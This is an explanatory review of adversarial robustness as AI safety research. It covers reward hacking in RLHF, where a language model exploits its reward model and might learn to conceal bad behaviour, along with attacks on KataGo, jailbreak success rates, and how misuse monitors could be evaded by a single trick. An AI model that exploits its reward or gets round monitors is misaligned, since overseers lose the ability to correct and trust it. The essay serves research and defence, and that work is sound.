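Gleave and McLean then estimated when adversarial robustness would be solved. They counted it as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a standard that tolerates many smaller failures. They gave a 20% chance that it would be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. They based the 45% partly on the history of cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades until designers produced some that have held up. Their argument that robustness might never be solved was that better machine learning would help attackers as much as defenders.

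Gleave and McLean thought a solution would probably not come in time, so they preferred alignment methods that still work when the helpers are vulnerable. For example, developers could stop the main system from querying its auditing tools, or use several very different helpers so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all. Gleave and McLean compared this to limiting what a computer program may do instead of fixing every bug in it. They considered ordinary robustness research crowded, with only modest progress, and hoped people wouldn't start to treat "safety" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing.

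### Go programs

Helpers may not become robust as they become more capable. Gleave and McLean's main evidence for this was an experiment on the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, because it was far better than any human and had learned by playing against an opponent that was always trying to win.

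The attacking program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The first version beat KataGo playing without looking ahead, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues patched that weakness and trained the attacking program again.

The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Amateurs could beat the attacker. Human experts who learned its trick could beat several superhuman programs with it.

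Gleave was also involved in a later attempt to fix the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training games. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but further training brought that attacker's win rate from 0% back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.
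- The team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81% of games at one superhuman setting, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, though it did worse when KataGo searched further ahead.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design. The ring attack beat that too.

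The nine-round defence is the most relevant to reward models, because developers also retrain those when they find exploits. Each new version of KataGo could usually beat the attackers it had already faced, but it didn't learn the general lesson about rings, which a beginner can pick up quickly. However, the test lets the attacker adapt after the program has stopped learning. A reward model can keep learning while it is in use, and the next objection to Gleave and McLean depends on this difference.

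### Unsafe or just expensive?

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, replied to Gleave that the reward model doesn't need to be robust as long as it is roughly right about the answers the language model currently gives, and developers collect fresh human labels often enough to keep it that way. Poor robustness then means developers have to buy more labels.

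Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways. Answer A is truly worth 8, and the reward model scores it 8. Answer B is worth 2, but the reward model scores it 9. At first, the model gives answer A 999 times in 1,000. If developers train it long enough on the score alone, it ends up always giving answer B. Its average score rises from about 8 to 9, while the true value of its answers falls from about 8 to 2.

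Now suppose people label some new answers during training. As B becomes common, they see it and rate it 2. The developers retrain the reward model, which now scores B at about 2, and further training brings the language model back to A. The developers have paid for extra labels and wasted some training, but they end up with the model they wanted.

Gleave agreed with this up to a point. But suppose there are a thousand more answers like B, each bad in a slightly different way and each scored 9. If the reward model learns from B what is wrong with all of them, one batch of labels is enough. If it learns only about B, the language model can keep moving on to the next bad answer. Gleave thought this could take exponentially more labels, in which case developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score answers directly. Explicit adversarial training had left models vulnerable,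 and Gleave saw no reason to expect the accidental version inside RLHF to do better.

New labels don't help if B also fools the people rating it, because they will give it a 9 and the retrained reward model will score it 9 too. Greenblatt accepted that RLHF needs people whom the model can't trick, but considered this a separate problem from the robustness of the reward model.

Developers also usually penalise the language model for moving far from where it started. With a penalty of strength β, the best the model can do is to give each answer y with a probability

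$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is its probability before training and r is its score. In the example, if β is 1, the model gives answer B only about 0.3% of the time. If β is 0.1, it gives B about 96% of the time. Both men thought the penalty helped. Gleave's concern was that a strong penalty also keeps the model away from good answers that it rarely gave at the start, including any that are better than people could write.

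Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed more deeply about what happens while B is winning. Greenblatt expected a model that exploits its reward model to be less useful but not dangerous. This kind of failure doesn't take a clever model, so it should appear early, and companies would have commercial reasons to fix it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might strengthen some part of the model that works against its designers. Later corrections might remove that part, or might train the model to conceal it. He also expected that training a model to do better than people would take so many steps that people couldn't provide enough labels.

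Gleave suggested reducing this risk by returning the language model to an earlier checkpoint after each batch of labels and retraining it with the corrected reward model. The final model would then never be rewarded for B. He expected this to be slower but safer. He also thought robustness was probably intractable and was more interested in systems that didn't need it, so the two agreed more about what to work on than about how worried to be.

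### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments tested parts of both positions. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly and that are unlike its training data. It reliably found them, even for large reward models such as Nemotron 340B. When the researchers added these answers to the reward model's training data, language models trained on its scores exploited it less and performed better. This is good evidence for the claim in the 2016 and 2021 agendas that adversarial training would help with reward hacking. The attacks were whole answers rather than small changes bounded by ε, so the result is not evidence that the kind of robustness most of the field had studied helps.

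Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy that Greenblatt relied on. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model, collecting new labels and retraining the reward model each time. A much larger reward model stood in for the human raters and supplied the "true" scores. In the first round, hard training eventually drove the true score below zero. By the fourth round this collapse no longer occurred, at least when each round started from the original language model, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the true ones. Some exploitation remained with every method they tried, and most methods improved little after the third round.

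The evidence so far mostly favours Greenblatt, but Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round. Restarting from the original language model, much as Gleave had suggested, was the most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's model, it did not recover from its early exploitation, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Bad training can therefore leave lasting damage, though here the damage was poor answers, not hidden goals. The stand-in for the raters also supplied the true score, so nothing could fool it, and the experiment did not test answers that trick people.

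Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can even make things worse. The language model produces the answers that the reward model learns from next, so it influences its own future scores. Ordinary RLHF ignores this influence, and they show that the language model can then settle into exploiting an error in the reward model that retraining reinforces. They call this alignment collapse. In their small simulations, it was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people valued, and larger reward models could help a great deal. That fits Greenblatt's expectation that RLHF gets easier with scale.

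Their remedy adds a correction to each answer's score. In its simplest form, the correction is

$$-\,\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(y) \rVert^2$$

where r is the score, U is the true value, and the last factor measures how easily retraining would change the score. If that factor is 1 and the correction has full weight, answer B drops from 9 to 2 and answer A stays at 8. Developers don't know U, of course, so a practical version estimates the error from how much the reward model's judgements moved when it was last retrained.

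Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on a language model with about a billion parameters and used another AI model to compare the answers with those from ordinary RLHF. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the version with access to the true preferences 63% of the time, but the practical version only 55% of the time. The team kept most of the reward model fixed and retrained only its final part, which may have made collapse more likely than in a commercial system. The correction changes how the language model trains against a flawed reward model, but doesn't make the reward model itself more robust. Gleave and McLean had hoped for this kind of method in 2023.

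## Language models and the case from misuse, 2023 to 2026

Greenblatt and Gleave were arguing about an attacker that nobody creates on purpose, a model that learns to exploit its own reward model. Chatbots renewed concern about human attackers, whom "Concrete Problems" had set aside as a security matter. Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but by 2023 researchers had found jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama. Gilmer and colleagues would have put these attackers in their last category, since a jailbreaker can submit any input.

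In 2023, Aidan O'Gara argued that this was reason enough to count adversarial robustness as AI safety research, whatever it did for reward models. The argument has four steps:

1. People could use a capable model to cause a catastrophe, for instance by building a biological weapon.
2. A model that could help them should refuse, and the models of 2023 did not refuse reliably.
3. Nobody is likely to fix this easily, because most defences of the previous decade had failed.
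4. Progress is still possible if researchers study realistic attackers, so more of them should work on it.

O'Gara conceded that the chatbots of 2023 might be no more use to a bioterrorist than a textbook. The first step of his argument was a forecast by Dario Amodei, the first author of "Concrete Problems" and by then the head of Anthropic, who had told Congress that he expected this to change within two to three years. Amodei was roughly right. Several developers now say their tests can't rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, according to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries.

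O'Gara supported the second step with measurements. One automated attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 46.9% of attempts but from Claude 2 in only 2.1%. A different attack succeeded 61% of the time against Claude 2, so the low score was weak evidence of how the model would do against other attacks.

O'Gara also stated two assumptions, that the most dangerous models would be closed and that attackers would be able to query them. A closed model is one whose parameters the developer keeps private. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it to stop refusing, however robust its refusals were. If a company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders can't jailbreak it, so robust refusals aren't needed to stop them. O'Gara expected both assumptions to hold for a few years. The first still holds, but the Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models, which anyone can download, only 3 to 12 months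 behind the best closed ones, and on those figures robust refusals delay a dangerous capability by months.

### Catching the attacker

Greenblatt agreed with almost all of this but thought there was an easier remedy. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, he assumed that an aspiring bioterrorist needs many hours of expert advice, which would take at least hundreds of queries, so the company would only have to catch one of those queries.

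Under this plan, the company removes dangerous biology from its main model's training data. Customers who need biology have to show identification, such as a passport, to use a separate model. Several different monitoring models score each query, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If the experts find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the customer and calls the FBI.

Suppose the experts can read one query in 1,000, and at that rate the monitors pick out 5% of dangerous queries. If an attacker sends 100 dangerous queries, the chance that all of them get through is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the company catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

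The result depends heavily on the number of queries the attacker needs. If ten are enough, the same monitors catch the attacker only 40% of the time. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model's answers might occasionally be good enough to make 1 to 30 queries dangerous, but doubted that this would help much with bioweapons.

The calculation also treats each query as an independent chance of detection, but an attacker who finds one trick that fools all the monitors can use it 100 times. Greenblatt hoped that attackers couldn't find such a trick without practising, and that the company would ban them while they practised. They might instead practise on a copy built from open models, as attackers on image classifiers had done, so Greenblatt wanted the company's own testers to try the same thing.

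Cybercrime needs a different version of the plan. Hackers are already plentiful, so a model does harm mainly by making their work cheaper, and Greenblatt thought a company might tolerate up to 100,000 bad queries before the damage reached $100 million. But the company probably can't remove hacking skills from its main model, and may not be able to check every customer's identity. Greenblatt said none of this helps with open-weight models.

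O'Gara replied that the plan still relies on automated monitors, which attackers can fool like any other model. Without them, people would have to read everything. O'Gara supposed that a subscriber sends 300 queries a month and that a reader paid $5 an hour spends 15 seconds on each. The reading would then cost $6.25 a month out of a $20 subscription. Robust monitors might cut that cost by 90% or 99%.

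O'Gara accepted that existing models could probably reach Greenblatt's 5%, but worried that new attacks, especially through images, would make monitoring harder. By the end they disagreed mainly about priorities. Greenblatt thought most people could do more good by working on misalignment, partly because misuse would hurt AI companies commercially, so the companies had their own reasons to prevent it. O'Gara wanted robustness to "count" as safety research, but to make up no more than 5% or 10% of it.

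### The record of broken defences

O'Gara's third step relies on the poor record of academic defences. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven hid the information that an attacker's search uses without removing the errors. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined thirteen more, whose designers had tried to test them against attacks adapted to the defence, and broke them all.

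In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that image classifiers should have been the easy case, because the mathematics used to train a classifier can also be used to search for its failures. Yet a leading security conference had just accepted a defence that Carlini broke by changing one character in the test code, which cut the model's accuracy from 92% to about 5%. Even for the best defences, accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 had levelled off after rising steadily up to 2020. It would have reached about 90% if the trend had continued. Researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in the field by then.

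Carlini expected robustness to be harder to measure in language models than in classifiers. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model has explained how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, because there are far fewer possible inputs. Carlini thought it might, but said nobody would be able to tell. Carlini could check an image defence in two days and knew of no one who could do the same for a language model.

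Carlini advised choosing alignment problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first, because otherwise "you're going to lose". He also gave a reason to consider attackers even where none exist. If someone tries and fails to make a model deceive its user, the model is very unlikely to do so by chance. This makes the field's skill at finding attacks useful for alignment, even if its defences are not.

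Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argued that research on language models was already repeating the pattern. They had three complaints:

- Researchers test alignment and robustness together. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, for example, though some developers never trained their models to avoid it.
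- The tests are complicated and hard to repeat. They often use another language model as the judge, and a new version of the judge can change the result.
- Researchers prefer to attack the newest commercial models, whose owners change them without saying how.

Automated attacks on language models were also weak, often failing even against models with no defence, so a defence that withstood them might have had no effect. Researchers could check an attack on an image model by letting it change the image without limit, since an attack that still failed had to be faulty, but they had no such check for language models.

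Schwinn and colleagues proposed simpler tasks on open models. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, and no judge would have to decide what counts as harm. Schwinn and colleagues also wanted public leaderboards and commercial models that stay fixed for a guaranteed period.

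One objection is that the field had already tried a simplified problem, small perturbations, and the solutions didn't carry over. Schwinn and colleagues raised much the same objection themselves, noting that people had jailbroken most leading models with simple rewording that automated attacks had missed. They also saw an advantage in working with text rather than images, because a second model can check the meaning of text, and filters on a model's inputs and outputs were already giving strong results.

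They doubted that outsiders would keep exposing bad defences, because attacks on language models cost so much to run. This was too pessimistic. The same year, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve recent defences with success rates above 90%, though the original reports had put attack success near zero, according to *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026).

### Do larger models resist better?

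The record of failed defences would matter less if robustness improved with model size, as many abilities have. FAR AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* cited both misuse and the exploitation of reward models as safety reasons to study this. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) report the full results in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which covers models from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters.

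Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. The trends were clearer with adversarial training. Larger models learned from fewer examples and were often more robust to kinds of attack they hadn't trained on.

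Howe and colleagues then compared what each side has to spend. If D is the computing power that goes into adversarial training, the amount A that an attacker needs for a fixed success rate grows roughly as

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

and s was below 1 for every model size they tested. If s were 0.5, for instance, doubling the defence would raise the attacker's cost by only about 40%, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would come out ahead. Larger models did shift the balance towards the defender, and if that trend continues, defence could eventually become cheaper than attack. There was a long way to go. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, said that defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers.

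Newer studies suggest that the protection gained from larger models and extra safety training depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attack needs before it succeeds half the time. Going from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion increased the computation needed twentyfold for the most demanding attack, but less than threefold for the least demanding. Within ten tries, the least demanding attack still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller one. Attackers can choose the least demanding method, so most of the gain from size is of little use. Extra safety training also had mixed effects. On one model, it cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised another's from 36% to 67%.

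*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that larger ones tended to be safer, but the trend was not statistically significant, and a 7-billion-parameter model was easier to break than one with 3 billion. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest models best resisted an attack on their reasoning. All of these studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none found that size could replace deliberate safety work.

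### A geometric argument

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, went back to image classifiers and treated their errors as an alignment problem in their own right. A CIFAR10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. They took the set of all pictures that a network calls a cat with more than 90% confidence, and asked how many dimensions it fills. To estimate this, they collected samples from the set and computed

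$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λ_j is how much the samples vary in direction j. If they vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

For real photographs of one class, d was about 10, but for an ordinary network it was about 3,060, nearly the whole space. Almost any picture is therefore close to an image that the network would confidently classify as a cat, which would explain why tiny changes are enough to change its output. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower d, but even the best were at about 250. Most of the samples looked like noise to a person, though a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

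Salvatore and colleagues call this misalignment because the network classifies as cats exponentially many pictures that a person would reject. They see adversarial examples as practice for the harder problem of getting AI to behave well across all possible inputs. Their evidence is a correlation, supported by a simplified geometric model, so it doesn't prove that lowering d would make a network robust. Calling the problem misalignment also stretches the term, since a classifier doesn't pursue anything. The argument would matter more for reward models, where a similar geometry would put high-scoring nonsense close to every answer, but the team didn't test any reward models.

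The Singapore Consensus calls a system robust if it keeps behaving as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including when someone designs inputs to make it fail. It notes that current alignment research has a similar aim, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists can't yet say what goals these systems have, if any. On these definitions a jailbroken model fails at both, and robustness is almost a part of alignment, whereas the 2021 agenda listed them separately. The definitions leave open whether a model that resists jailbreaks is any less likely to have harmful goals of its own.

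### Safeguards in 2026

Companies now rely on several layers of defence, much as Greenblatt proposed, and independent groups test these defences. On 29 July 2026, FAR AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

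Two days earlier, the technology company Cisco had seemed to find the opposite. No chatbot in its test fully resisted questions about biological weapons, and some attacks succeeded 88% of the time, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). Both results can be right, since getting some forbidden information out of a model is easier than getting reliable help from it.

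Strict safeguards also block legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, but continued to block areas such as virology. Greenblatt's calculation had assumed a false alarm rate of one in 1,000.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives an idea of how much each layer of safeguards contributes. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, and the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters had presumably been blocking requests that the model itself would have answered. OpenAI then supplied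 an updated version that refused every request.

The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In the November reports on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 tries on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon, unless the developer noticed the failed attempts and banned the attacker first.
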